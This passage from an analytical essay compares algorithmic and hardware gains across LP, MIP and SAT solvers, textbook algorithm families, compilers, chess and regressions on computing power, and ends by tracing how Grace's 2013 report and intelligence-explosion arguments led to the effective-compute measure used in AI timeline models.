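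Cook's objection to the LP speedup, that the gain depends on problem size, therefore applies widely. About a quarter of the families improved less than hardware for problems of size one thousand but more for problems of size one billion. People who cite the survey often omit this dependence on size. The survey's opening summary says that 30 to 43 percent of families matched or beat hardware on "moderate-sized problems", which combines the results for a million and a billion and leaves out the 18 percent for a thousand. *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives the whole range as the result for a million.

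The median could also fall close to zero if a few families were reclassified, because the families form two clusters with few in between. Nearly half show almost no improvement, and the median family is one of the least improved of the rest. The earlier draft classified the algorithms into 128 families instead of 113, and its medians were the same. Its shares of families that beat hardware were also nearly the same, at 17, 30 and 45 percent. But both versions rely on the same set of textbooks.

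### What worst-case growth misses

Sherry and Thompson's measure would miss most of the progress in SAT and MIP solvers. They count a family's move from one exponential algorithm to another as no effective improvement, because large problems remain out of reach either way. Clause learning saves an enormous amount of work on real SAT problems, but every known exact SAT algorithm still takes exponential time on the hardest formulas, so their measure would show no progress in SAT solving.

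For linear programming, the measure would understate some gains and overstate others. The simplex method can take exponentially many steps on specially constructed models, so the 43,500-fold gain within that method would count as zero. The switch to polynomial-time methods would count as a huge advance, even though the dual simplex method beat the barrier method on LAU2. So some families that look stagnant in the survey may have improved a great deal in practice.

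Other choices make progress look too fast. The first algorithm in a family is often a brute-force method that nobody would use on a large problem. In the *maximum subarray* problem, the task is to find the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum. In the list 3, −5, 4, −1, 2, −6, that run is 4, −1, 2, with a sum of 5. Ulf Grenander posed the problem in 1977 with a method that adds up every possible run separately, which takes about *n*³ steps. He soon found one that takes *n*², and in 1982 Joseph Kadane reached *n*. Kadane's method goes through the list once and keeps track of the best sum ending at the current number:

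best sum ending here = max(current number, current number + best sum ending at the previous number)

For the list above, this gives 3, −2, 4, 3, 5, −1, and the largest value is the answer.

On a list of a million numbers, going from *n*³ to *n* cuts the number of steps by a factor of a trillion. But the brute-force *n*³ method would need 10¹⁸ steps, or about 32 years at a billion steps per second, and its inventor replaced it within two years. Measured from Grenander's *n*² method, the gain is a factor of a million. The starting point matters as much here as in the Poisson example.

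The yearly rates also average over long periods without any improvement. The growth rate of the running time for the maximum subarray problem has not improved since 1982, and it cannot, because any method has to read all *n* numbers. In the 1970s researchers improved 34 percent of the families then known, and the share fell in later decades. Improvements are rare and large, unlike the steady gains in hardware. A family at *n*³ had an average chance of 1.55 percent per year of dropping to *n*². A long-run average is therefore a poor forecast for any single family, and probably too high for most families today.

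Worst-case growth also leaves out constant factors. If algorithms with better growth usually had larger constants, the survey would overstate progress. Sherry and Thompson checked this by reconstructing step counts from published program outlines. They could do this for the first and last algorithms in 65 percent of the families, and the gains there were nearly the same with the constants included.

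They name fast matrix multiplication as an exception, because its constants are so large that, to their knowledge, nobody has implemented the Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm of 1990 or its successors. The families they could not check may include more such cases, since the steps of complicated algorithms are harder to count. Running time also depends on more than the number of steps, because two programs with equal step counts can differ greatly in how often they fetch data from memory.

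Using textbooks as the source brings back some of the selection bias that Sherry and Thompson wanted to avoid, because a problem with several clever solutions makes a better chapter than one where nothing beats brute force. Taking books from every decade helps, since an author in the 1960s could not know which problems would later see progress. But later books also add problems, perhaps because somebody had just found a good algorithm for them.

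### Finished problems, memory and approximation

Some families stopped improving because their algorithms can't get any better in this sense. No method that sorts by comparing pairs of items can beat *n* log *n* in the worst case, and merge sort already achieves that. Emily Liu and colleagues checked the survey's families for such limits. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (Rome, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites their work as showing that 64 percent had reached them, while *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) cites it for "around half". On either figure, a lack of recent progress often means that a family has reached its limit, and more research could improve only constants or performance on typical inputs.

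Rome and colleagues, who work with Thompson at MIT, extended the survey to the working memory that algorithms in 118 families need beyond their input and output. Nearly 80 percent of the families had not improved on the memory use of their first algorithm. Many had little room to improve, since in 84 percent of families the best algorithm's working memory grows no faster than the size of the problem.

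In the other 20 percent, algorithms reduced memory needs faster than memory chips gained access speed, which rose about 3 percent a year after 2000. Rome and colleagues also found that in 17 percent of families, no single algorithm is best for both speed and memory. A user with little memory may be unable to run the fastest algorithm, so the speed gains overstate what that user gets.

Li and colleagues, from the same group, added approximate algorithms with a proven limit on the error, which can take far less computation than exact ones. For the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of stops, an exact solution for 85,900 stops took 136 processor-years. An algorithm that guarantees a trip at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest can handle up to 100,000 stops in minutes.

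But only about a fifth of the 118 problems have benefited substantially from approximation. At any given problem size and error tolerance, 85 to 90 percent show no noticeable speedup over the best exact algorithm. Li and colleagues include only methods whose error has been analyzed, so many heuristics that people use in practice are still left out.

The re-tests of the showcase domains look fairly ordinary compared with these results. Koch and colleagues' figures imply algorithmic gains of about 12 percent a year for LP and 22 percent for MIP since 2001, while the median for textbook problems of size one million is 15 percent. The methods differ so much that the similarity may be a coincidence. The production-planning model, whose algorithms doubled in speed every year for fifteen years, is far from typical on any of these measures.

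### Compilers and bloated software

Textbook algorithms are only part of what computers run, and some observers think ordinary software improves much more slowly. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting considered compilers, the programs that translate a programmer's code into machine instructions. He supposed that a compiler's optimizations make programs four times as fast and that researchers needed 36 years to develop them. At that rate, compilers double the speed of programs every 18 years, or add about 4 percent a year. Proebsting picked the round numbers to get 18 years, to parallel the 18 months of Moore's law.

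Scott (2001), in *On Proebsting's Law*, ran the experiment Proebsting had suggested, timing standard benchmark programs with the compiler's optimizations switched on and off. Optimization made programs that work mainly with whole numbers 3.3 times as fast and scientific programs 8.1 times as fast. Over 45 years of compiler research, those gains come to roughly 3 and 5 percent a year, compared with the 60 percent a year Scott expected from hardware.

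Switching off optimization in a modern compiler only approximates using an old one. Scott notes that the integer programs still benefited from some optimization, so their 3.3-fold gain is probably too low. The unoptimized version of the scientific programs came from a different compiler, so their 8.1-fold gain also includes any difference in quality between the two compilers.

A blog post with the same title, *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), compares LLVM 2.7, from 2010, with LLVM 11, from 2020, by compiling a library for processing 3D shapes with each and timing the results on one machine. The newer compiler took about twice as long to compile the library, but the code it produced was typically 10 to 20 percent faster, a gain of 1 to 2 percent a year. The post warns against reading much into one evening's work on a single library, especially since programmers had already tuned this code by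 hand and left the compiler less to improve.

These tests all show that compilers improve slowly, but a compiler is a narrow example of software. It has to preserve what the programmer wrote, so it generally can't replace an *n*² method with an *n* log *n* one. Computational Complexity's *moores law of code optimization* (2015) also mentions the reply that some optimizations eventually move into the hardware, where their benefits count as hardware gains. Scott cites a colleague's argument that good compilers let programmers use more convenient languages without losing much speed. A benchmark of fixed programs doesn't measure that benefit.

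In *A Plea for Lean Software* (1995), the computer scientist Niklaus Wirth went further, quoting a "law" that he credited to Reiser: "Software is getting slower more rapidly than hardware becomes faster." Around 1970 a text editor needed as little as 8,000 bytes of storage, and by 1995 program editors needed 100 times as much. Wirth blamed vendors who added almost any feature that customers wanted, and deadlines that left no time to simplify.

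Wirth offers the law with "a touch of humor" and says that such rules can be neither proved nor refuted. His figures are for software size, not speed. A new editor also does more than an old one, so comparing their running times would not measure an algorithmic gain on a fixed task. Wirth considered many of the new features inessential, and he had some evidence that software could be smaller. He and a colleague built Oberon, an operating system whose core, including an editor and a compiler, took up less than 200 kilobytes. But they kept the core small partly by leaving out icons and graphics, which many users wanted.

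### Unused gains in neglected code

If programmers have let software grow wasteful, cleaning it up would make it much faster. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) argue in *There's plenty of room at the Top* that better software, algorithms and processor designs are the most promising sources of speed as chips stop shrinking. Thompson also co-wrote the survey of 113 algorithm families.

Their best-known example multiplies two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. According to besthub.dev, a simple Python program took about seven hours. Rewriting it in Java made it 10.8 times as fast, and moving from Java to C added a factor of 4.4. Using all 18 processor cores, arranging the data to suit the processor's fast memory and using instructions that handle several numbers at once cut the time to 0.41 seconds. The total speedup is a factor of about 60,000, the product of 47 from changing the language and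 about 1,300 from the remaining steps.

All the versions do essentially the same arithmetic, so Sherry and Thompson's measure would show no improvement. But the machine stays the same, so the whole factor of 60,000 is an algorithmic gain in the broad sense that includes better engineering. Much of the last factor of 1,300 also depends on how the code interacts with the hardware, because it could not have been achieved on a processor with one core and no such instructions.

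This example is also a showcase. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) describes Python as "completely unsuited" to the task and the expected results as very exaggerated. Emery Berger, a computer scientist at UMass Amherst, says Python is usually 100 to 1,000 times slower and that the 60,000 figure applies to some tasks.

Programmers who need fast matrix multiplication also rarely write it themselves in Python, since they can call a library. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes a quick test in which the numpy library multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices in about 40 milliseconds, while simple Python loops took more than two minutes. Another case from the same author, a company's recommendation program that took about a second per request, may be a better guide to neglected code. Rewriting it in C cut the time to less than 10 milliseconds, a speedup of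 at least 100 times in a program that people were using.

Slow code is often a reasonable choice. In the MIT lecture *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, Leiserson (2018) lists qualities that programmers value more than speed, such as correctness, clarity and ease of maintenance, and calls performance a currency that can buy these qualities. The unused gains are real, but someone has to pay for the programming and accept code that is harder to change. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* describes the expected gains as "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns.

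The matrix example also shows how soon these gains can run out. The Python program ran at about 0.0006 percent of the processor's peak speed. The final version is 60,000 times faster and runs at more than a third of the peak. On the same machine, it can be sped up by at most another factor of about 3 without a method that needs less arithmetic.

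## What the cases share and where they differ

Few of the studies discussed so far measured the same thing. The table lists their main results. Gains are factors unless the cell gives a yearly rate, and an empty cell means the study has no usable figure.

| Case | Design | Held fixed | Hardware gain | Algorithmic gain | Algorithms' log share | Choice of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP, planning model, 1988–2003 | Old and new software on one PC | Model, machine | 1,000 (assumed) | 43,500 | 61% | Afterwards, probably for its large speedup |
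| LP, many models, 1988–2004 | Old and new software compared | Models | 1,600 | 3,300 | 52% | By a solver developer |
| LP, 2001–2020 | Old and new software on one PC | Models, machine | 20 | 9 | 42% | Public benchmarks, if both generations solved them |
| MIP, 1991–2007 | Twelve versions on identical machines | Models, machine | About 400 (estimated) | 68 to 29,000 | 41–63% | From a developer's library |
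| MIP, 2001–2020 | Old and new software on one PC | Models, machine | 20 | 50 | 57% | Public collections, if both generations solved them |
| SAT, solvers of 2003 and 2016–2019 | Time-leap test (revised) | Problems, time and memory limits | From 41 to 91 problems solved | From 41 to 92 problems solved | | Older competition problems |
| SAT, 2007–2009 | Repeated competition problems | Problems, machines | | 15% a year | | Problems solved in both years |
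| Factoring, 1990–2009 | Records compared with a formula | Length of the number | 10,000, including budgets | 14,000 | 51% | Successive records |
| Discrete logarithm, 2016–2019 | Old and new programs on identical processors | Processor | 1.3 per core | 2.9 | 81% | The record-setters' own computation |
| Chess ratings, 1985–2007 | Record minus an assumed hardware effect | | | | | Top engine of each year |
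| Chess, 1994–2021 | Old engine on a modern computer | Level of play | 200 | 800 | 56% | An old engine that still ran |
| Chess, 2013–2021 | Old engine on a modern computer | Level of play | 8 | 32 | 63% | Two versions of a leading engine |
| Poisson equation, 1947–1983 | Operation counts | Grid size | 17 million (Moore's law) | 17 million | 50% | Afterwards, to support a case for funding |
| Spin models, 1970–1995 | Expert estimate | | 1,000 | 10 million | 70% | Afterwards, to support a case for funding |
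| Textbook families, sizes 1,000, 1 million and 1 billion | Worst-case step counts | Problem size | 32% a year | 6, 15 and 28% a year | 17, 33 and 47% | Textbooks, regardless of progress |
| Compilers, 45 years | Optimization on and off | Programs, machine | 60% a year (expected) | 3–5% a year | 5–9% | Standard benchmark programs |

The LP and MIP rows for 2001 to 2020 are the easiest to compare, because Koch and colleagues used the same PC and nearly the same rules for both. The LP row for 1988 to 2004 measures much the same thing on different models. The two chess rows also belong together, and one can compare their log shares with the solvers' by treating "play at this level" as a fixed task.

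The other rows need more care. The time-leap test counts solved problems, which don't convert into a speedup, and Elo points have no log share. The factoring hardware gain includes bigger budgets, while the discrete logarithm gain leaves out any extra cores per processor. The Poisson figures are in operations, not seconds. The textbook row uses worst-case growth. SAT solvers would show no progress on that measure, so the row's low shares don't contradict the solver results.

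Most of the solver and chess rows also lean toward algorithms, because tests on a modern machine credit algorithms with the whole interaction.

### Patterns in the gains

Algorithmic gains grow with the size or difficulty of the problem in almost every domain. The largest linear programs gained about nine times as much as the average one between 1997 and 2001, and SAT problems that took over 100 seconds improved almost three times as fast as those that took less than one. The hardware gain varies much less, so a study's choice of test problems can determine which gain is larger. Somebody who solves the same small model every week therefore gets most of their speedup from hardware, while somebody whose models grow with each new computer gets more from algorithms.

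Examples chosen in hindsight usually show larger gains than tests planned in advance. The clearest case is the gap between Marques-Silva's problems and the SAT competitions, but the two sets also cover different years, so hindsight explains only part of the gap. A list fixed in advance can also show fast progress. In the 2003 MIPLIB collection, the number of models without a known optimum fell from 35 to 4 in seven years.

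Smooth averages can hide large jumps on single problems. In the SAT competitions, Grace found that the ratio of new to old solving time was spread almost evenly between zero and one. Solving times changed by less than 1 percent in two years for about 6 percent of the problems, and a few problems took two to ten times longer than before. Marques-Silva's list contains more extreme cases. No solver finished 2dlx__bug005 within 3,000 seconds in 1994, 1996 or 1998, but in 2001 it took 2.9 seconds. No solver he tried from 1994 to 2008 could solve c6288. A yearly rate of improvement describes neither problem and would be a poor forecast for any other single problem.

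### Why the two gains look similar

In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, the economist Robin Hanson (2013) wrote that the growth rates of hardware and algorithms seemed "well within a factor of two" of each other, a coincidence that "cries out for explanation". Huge, closely coordinated companies make chips, while many small groups, copying from each other, write algorithms. Few other technologies have improved nearly as fast as either.

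If one rate is at most twice the other, algorithms' log share lies between 33 and 67 percent. Nine of the thirteen rows that have a log share fall entirely within that range. But the range is wide enough that a total speedup of one million could combine a hardware gain of 10,000 with an algorithmic gain of 100, or the reverse. The two gains therefore look less similar as factors than as logarithms.

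Hanson considered four common causes:

- Digital technologies may simply improve quickly, because people can reason about them formally. He objected that many other digital technologies don't improve this fast.
- Better software tools may help both chip designers and programmers. He noted that accounts of either field give such tools little credit.
- New algorithms may be what makes each generation of chips possible. That wasn't the story he had heard.
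- Faster hardware may let researchers explore more ideas for algorithms. This fitted what he knew about how people design them.

He favored the last explanation, that faster hardware might help people find better algorithms, and soon added a variant. Researchers may already know better algorithms that have too much overhead for small machines, and users may adopt them as machines grow.

#### Using better algorithms

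Moving to larger problems can make the algorithmic gain grow as fast as the hardware gain, even if research stops. Suppose an old method needs *n*² steps for a problem of size *n*, and a new method needs *n*. A computer that can do *C* steps in a day can solve a problem of size *C* with the new method. The old method would need *C*² steps for that problem, so the algorithmic gain is *C*² / *C* = *C*. If the computer becomes 1,000 times faster and is used for the largest problem it can now solve in a day, the algorithmic gain also becomes 1,000 times larger, although neither method has changed.

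If the old method takes *n*^*a* steps and the new one *n*^*b*, the gain on the largest feasible problem is

*C*^((*a* − *b*)/*b*)

When a new algorithm cuts the number of steps from *n*^*a* to *n*^*b*, the algorithmic gain grows at the same rate as computer speed, *C*, only if *a* is twice *b*. If the steps fall from *n*³ to *n*², the gain grows as the square root of *C*. For the Poisson equation, where they fall from *n*⁷ to *n*³, it grows as *C*^(4/3), so a computer 1,000 times faster raises the algorithmic gain 10,000-fold. Algorithmic gains therefore depend on hardware gains but need not equal them.

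There is good evidence that algorithmic gains depended on hardware gains in some fields. The number field sieve became useful for factoring records only when computers could handle numbers long enough for it to beat the quadratic sieve. In chess, most of the algorithmic gain since the mid-1990s seems to appear only with more computation than a home computer of that time could supply.

The SAT test supports the same conclusion. In the original version by Fichte and colleagues, the three new solvers ranked in opposite orders on the new and old machines, perhaps partly because of tuning to modern hardware. The solvers differed little on the new machine because all three solved nearly all the problems, but they differed more on the old one.

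#### Finding better algorithms

It is harder to tell whether faster machines also help researchers discover algorithms. Stockfish's developers rely on a very large number of test games, and MIP developers test each change on large libraries of models. Slower computers would have allowed fewer of these tests. Clause learning is a counterexample, since it reduced the time needed to solve some problems far more quickly than machines were improving.

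If hardware drives algorithms, algorithmic progress should slow down when hardware progress does. The LP rows fit this. Between 1988 and 2004, hardware became about 59 percent faster each year and LP algorithms about 66 percent. Between 2001 and 2020, the rates were about 16 and 12 percent. MIP is less clear, because whether its algorithmic progress slowed sharply or only moderately depends on which figure one accepts for the earlier period. LP progress may also have slowed for reasons unrelated to hardware, because by 2004 developers had already put the best-known ideas into their solvers.

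Because single processors were no longer improving quickly but parallel machines were, Hanson predicted more specifically that progress would slow for algorithms that run one step at a time and continue for parallel ones. LP again fits fairly well, since the simplex method stalled for about a decade and newer methods improved rapidly on graphics processors. SAT doesn't fit, because single-core solvers kept improving.

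The SAT result counts against the idea that faster hardware mainly lets people use better algorithms, but it is little evidence of whether faster hardware helps people find them. A researcher with 1,000 cores can test a single-core solver on 1,000 problems at once, so parallel machines can speed up research on algorithms that don't run in parallel.

Hanson argued that if hardware gains drive algorithmic gains, it is much better to subsidize hardware research, because the algorithms will follow anyway, though a bit later. He also thought this dependence would make huge gains from self-improving algorithms less likely.

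#### Research spending

Hardware and algorithms may also have improved at similar rates because the computing industry put more and more money and people into both. This explanation requires spending on the two to have grown at similar rates and produced similar returns, and nobody has good enough data to check. Grace points out that even when one person writes a chess program, it is unclear how much time they spend on it and how many of its ideas come from other people. Most of the Go programs she looked at came from individuals, pairs or university groups. The amounts spent on Go programs and on chips were obviously very different, though their growth rates might still have been similar.

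One example suggests that money can speed up software without better hardware. In the online discussion of Grace's report, a reader compared web browsers from 2002 and 2012 on the same machine. The newer browser ran one JavaScript benchmark 134 times as fast, an algorithmic gain of more than 60 percent a year. During that time, four large companies were competing to have the fastest browser. The reader couldn't tell how objective the benchmark was, and much of the gain probably came from applying known compiler techniques to a language that had received little attention. Still, compilers for older languages improved by only 3 to 5 percent a year over their whole history. If spending drives progress, we should expect such differences between fields, and there is no reason every field should improve at the same rate as hardware.

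#### Selection of examples

The similarity may be mostly limited to the examples people chose. A participant in the same discussion thought Grace had picked her domains largely because the data were easy to get, "to start under the streetlight". Sherry and Thompson complain that claims about algorithmic progress have often rested on "inadequate data or narrowly focused problems".

Selection can exclude both the smallest and the largest gains. Fields with little progress attract few studies, and a sudden, enormous gain may look too unusual to include. Another reader mentioned a claim made in a talk that verifiable computation, which lets a user check a result without repeating all the work, had improved by 20 orders of magnitude in three years. Hardware can't have improved that fast. Leaving out both extremes would make the remaining examples look similar.

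The examples are also less independent than they seem. Hanson's evidence included the 43-million-fold LP speedup, a statement that algorithms and hardware had contributed about equally to LP, and early results from Grace's report, which discusses the same LP speedup. He also quoted gains of 10⁴ from hardware and 10⁶ from software for sparse linear systems, and of 10⁷ from hardware and 10¹⁰ from software for the N-body problem, which is to compute the motion of many objects under forces such as their mutual gravity. Software's share of these gains on a log scale is 60 and 59 percent, but he gave no test problem or method for either pair of figures.

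The best evidence for selection comes from Sherry and Thompson's textbook families. If some common cause made algorithms improve as fast as hardware, most families should have improved at roughly the hardware rate. Instead, nearly half improved very little, while a small group improved enormously. Improvements in actual running time might be less spread out than improvements in worst-case growth. Even so, selection and the generous factor of two together probably explain most of the apparent match. The growth of problem sizes explains some of the rest.

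A broader experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would randomly sample problems that people solved in each decade, and run old and new programs on both old and new machines. If the log shares varied widely, selection would be the main reason for the match. If they clustered around one half, researchers would have reason to look for a common cause. New programs that did well even on old machines would be evidence against the idea that hardware merely made known methods usable. Dated records of research hours and testing budgets could show whether algorithmic progress followed money, access to faster machines, or neither.

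### Regressions on computing power

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) seem to reach a very different conclusion in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. They collected records of performance and computing power in five fields and fitted a straight line to each field's data, with the logarithm of computing power on one axis. They report that computing power "explains" 49 to 94 percent of the variation in performance.

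| Field | Performance measure | Change per tenfold computing power | *R*² | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | +242 | 0.88 | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | +246 | 0.49 | 104 |
| Weather, 3 to 7 days ahead | Temperature error, °F | −0.30 to −0.36 | 0.73–0.94 | 18–22 |
| Protein folding | Match with the real structure, 0 to 100 | +6.7 | 0.87 | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Successful offshore wells, percentage points | +43 | 0.85 | 33 |

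*R*² measures how closely the points follow the line, from 0 for no fit to 1 for a perfect one, not how much of the progress computing power caused. Suppose that a tenfold increase in either computing power or algorithmic efficiency adds 100 points to a program's rating, and that both rise tenfold every decade. The rating then rises by 200 points per decade. A regression on computing power alone finds a gain of 200 points per tenfold increase, with an *R*² of 1. It attributes the whole gain to computing power, although algorithms supplied half of it.

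In symbols, let performance be *P* = *a* log *C* + *b* log *A*, where *C* is computing power and *A* is algorithmic efficiency. If log *A* rises in step with computing power, so that log *A* = *k* log *C*, then

*P* = (*a* + *bk*) log *C*

The regression's estimate of the effect of computing power is *a* + *bk*, although a faster machine alone would add only *a*. The problem is likely to be serious here because computing power rose steadily. At the US weather agency NOAA, the calendar year alone predicts the logarithm of computing power with an *R*² of 0.98. Anything else that improved steadily over those decades, such as forecasting algorithms or satellite observations, would fit the forecast errors almost as well.

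Thompson and colleagues partly acknowledge this. In their conclusion, they credit computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it" with half or more of all improvement. For chess, they say the remaining 12 percent of the variation might come from algorithms improving independently of computing power. This claim is much weaker than saying that faster machines alone produced 88 percent of the progress. The regression also can't separate algorithms that needed faster machines from algorithms that merely appeared in the same years.

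#### Running the same program with more computing power

A test with a fixed program measures *a* directly. Hippke's chess experiments imply that Rebel gained about 119 points per tenfold increase in computation, about half the regression's 242. Stockfish 3 gained about 209, and Thompson and colleagues cite a planning estimate of 200 from the Deep Blue team. So in chess, faster machines alone may account for between half and most of the regression's slope.

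The chess regression also measures computing power in positions examined per second, so code that examines positions faster counts as more computing power even on the same machine.

In protein folding, the difference is much larger. An appendix to the study uses data from Rosetta@home, a volunteer computing network whose researchers tested the effect of calculating more models for each protein. On the hardest proteins, the table shows a gain of 0.003 per tenfold increase, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. That would be 0.3 points out of 100, compared with 6.7 in the main regression. The text of the appendix gives the gain as 3 percent, but even 3 points would be less than half of 6.7. The main regression has only five data points, and two of them are DeepMind's AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2, which differed from earlier programs in much more than computing power.

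#### What causes what

Thompson and colleagues defend their causal language by pointing to experiments within each field. NOAA, for example, can give a forecast two hours of computing time instead of the usual one and see whether it improves. They add that organizations spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these computers because they were convinced that computing power improved results. Both arguments support the claim that computing power helps, but the slopes in the table could still include algorithmic gains, and the study doesn't replace them with the experiments' results.

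Better algorithms can also lead people to use more computing power. Go programs improved greatly in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by simulating many continuations of the game. According to Thompson and colleagues, the creators of MoGo adopted this method and chose to run it on supercomputers in 2008. Computing power jumped because a new algorithm could make good use of it, but the regression attributes the resulting gain in strength to computing power.

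To check whether the trends merely rise together, Thompson and colleagues also compare changes from one observation to the next. The chess gain falls from 242 to 93 points per tenfold increase in computing power, with an *R*² of 0.03. The Go gain falls less, from 246 to 209 points. In weather forecasting, only the three-day forecasts still show a statistically significant effect. They note that this test is demanding, because programmers may need time to exploit a new machine. The chess result is weak evidence either way, since its typical error of 1,767 points is implausibly large for a change from one program to the next. The test also can't separate hardware gains from algorithmic gains when a new program arrives with both a better algorithm and a much bigger computer, as AlphaGo did.

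## From Grace's 2013 report to effective compute in timeline models

Around 2012, writers on AI began to use figures like these to consider how much an AI might improve by working on its own algorithms, a use that most of the people who measured them hadn't had in mind. An AI is a program, so if better algorithms made other programs thousands of times faster, they might also improve an AI enormously, without new chips. The statistician I. J. Good had described the extreme case in 1965, when he argued that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one, which would set off an "intelligence explosion".

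### Early arguments from linear programming and chess

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) lists ways a mind running on a computer could outdo a human one. One is improving its own algorithms, and here Sotala repeats PCAST's figures for linear and mixed-integer programming. He concludes only that algorithms have "sometimes" mattered more than hardware, which a single example can support.

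The solver record is much weaker evidence about AI. The gain PCAST reported in linear programming took people fifteen years to achieve, and the average model gained much less. In Sotala's simplest case, an AI finds a paper describing a better version of an algorithm it already runs and switches to it. That seems plausible, but the solver record doesn't show how many such papers an AI would find or how much they would help.

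Eliezer Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he wanted a more systematic argument about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further improvement an AI gets from each improvement it makes to itself. He compared this to a nuclear pile, where each fission causes *k* further fissions on average. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1, grows at a manageable pace if *k* is slightly above 1, and makes the pile explode if *k* is well above 1.

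Self-improvement might fizzle because many problems need exponentially more computation for each further step in performance. It might resemble ordinary economic growth, in which each project contributes only a small part of the progress. Or it might explode, as Yudkowsky expected, because an AI could use its discoveries to give itself a larger or better-designed brain, which people have never been able to do.

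Among other evidence, he writes that chess algorithms had recently improved much faster than chess hardware. He compares Deep Blue, rated about 2,700 on 11.8 billion floating-point operations per second, with Deep Rybka 3, rated 3,202 on a desktop processor with 2.4 billion. Neither speed is a good measure of chess computation. Deep Blue's figure probably leaves out its special chess chips. The desktop processor's figure equals its clock speed, but it had four cores, each able to do several operations per clock cycle, so its true speed was probably higher than 11.8 billion. Hippke's later comparison of Stockfish versions supports the general claim better.

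Yudkowsky objected to picking a historical growth curve and extending it to AI. Chess ratings, chip speeds and scientific output all grew differently, so anyone can find a precedent for the conclusion they already favor. He proposed looking for the causes behind the curves. For chess, that would mean describing how programs improve with computing power and with the total time engineers have spent on the algorithms.

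To explain why this matters, he recalls asking the futurist Ray Kurzweil about a chart on which Moore's law continued at its old pace even after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. He asked why the next generation of chips would still take as long to develop if the researchers designing it ran on such computers. The same objection applies to any forecast in which algorithms improve by a fixed factor per calendar year.

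Yudkowsky also dismissed attempts to predict from hardware trends when AI would arrive. How much a computer can achieve depends on the algorithms available, so he thought there was no fixed amount of computing power at which AI would appear. Even if hardware were predictable, he wrote, "a predictable number times an unpredictable number is an unpredictable number". Forecasters soon added a trend for algorithms to the trend for hardware, which was roughly the approach he considered hopeless.

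### Grace's first glances

Yudkowsky's proposal needed data, and MIRI published some the same year in the report by Katja Grace, then a visiting researcher. MIRI's *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released* describes the report's purpose as shedding light on the question Yudkowsky had raised.

Grace opens with a list of questions about an intelligence explosion. The speed of algorithmic progress might indicate how long the explosion would take. She suggests that if algorithms reliably become twice as good in six months to five years, an explosion might take about that long too. Large jumps in algorithmic progress would make it easier for a small group to pull ahead, while sharing between groups would make it harder. The effect of adding researchers to a team would indicate how much faster research might go once AIs could contribute.

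Grace calls the report "a collection of first glances". It gathers easily found data on SAT solving, games, factoring, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning, with little analysis. Nearly all the data concern results rather than the effort behind them. She would have liked to know how much improvement a year of an intelligent person's time produces, but could rarely find out how much time anyone had spent. So the report measures how much algorithms improved per year, which is the kind of curve Yudkowsky wanted to explain.

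People mostly remember Grace's 2013 report for its conclusion that, in many of the areas it covered, gains from algorithms had been "roughly fifty to one hundred percent as large as those from hardware". If "large" refers to the number of doublings, algorithms would account for 33 to 50 percent of the total improvement, measured in doublings. The range is Grace's judgment rather than an average, and the underlying data are in units as different as running times and Elo points.

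Two domains with yearly rates fall outside the range. If hardware doubled in speed every two years, MIP solvers, which she reports doubled in speed every year, improved at 200 percent of the hardware rate. SAT solvers improved at 30 percent of it if they needed 10 percent less time each year, the round figure in her conclusion. Her more detailed figure of 19 percent would bring SAT up to about 60 percent, but MIP would still be far above the range.

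Machine learning, the domain closest to AI, contributed nothing to Grace's headline figure because she had no way to separate hardware gains from algorithmic gains there. Her findings in that domain were mostly discouraging. The computer scientist Ernest Davis described vision and language programs that quickly reached a level well below human ability and then improved only slowly. In speech recognition, errors fell by a steady amount each time the training data grew by the same factor, and by one extrapolation, perfect transcription would require between 600,000 and 10 million hours of recordings.

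In an image-recognition contest in October 2012, Geoffrey Hinton's team had an error rate of 15 percent when everyone else had 25. In an email about the contest, the AI researcher Yann LeCun attributed the result to an old kind of network, a very efficient program for graphics processors, a large dataset and eight months of trying out tricks. The network, AlexNet, is now usually taken as the start of the deep learning boom. By LeCun's account, better machines had made a known method practical, as larger computers had earlier done for the number field sieve.

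Grace suggested looking at more SAT competitions and more domains, and running old programs on modern hardware. People did all of this, but mostly years later and for other reasons. In the meantime, her summary circulated without that follow-up work. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) gives the same 50 to 100 percent "with low confidence" and adds that nobody there had recently examined the topic carefully. It also warns that the numbers stop at 2013 and that machine learning had sped up since then.

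The report also entered at least one mathematical model of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, the intelligence *I* of an AI project depends on its software *S* and its hardware *H*:

*I* = ln(*SH*) = ln *S* + ln *H*

Doubling *S* or *H* adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to intelligence, however good the software or hardware already is. If *S* or *H* grows by constant amounts, each addition helps less than the last. The page calls these diminishing returns broadly consistent with Grace's trends. They resemble her account of chess, but Hippke's tests later contradicted that account. Grace's data also come from narrow programs, so they can't show that an AI's general intelligence would follow the same formula.

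### Effective compute

The product *SH* is close to what forecasters now call *effective compute*, which is physical computation multiplied by an algorithmic efficiency factor:

*E*(*t*) = *C*(*t*) × *A*(*t*)

*A*(*t*) = computation needed for a fixed result in the base year / computation needed for it in year *t*

Here *C* is the computation actually used, usually to train the largest AI models, and *A* is 1 in the base year. If training takes a tenth as many operations as it did in the base year, *A* is 10, and a given amount of computation counts as ten times as much.

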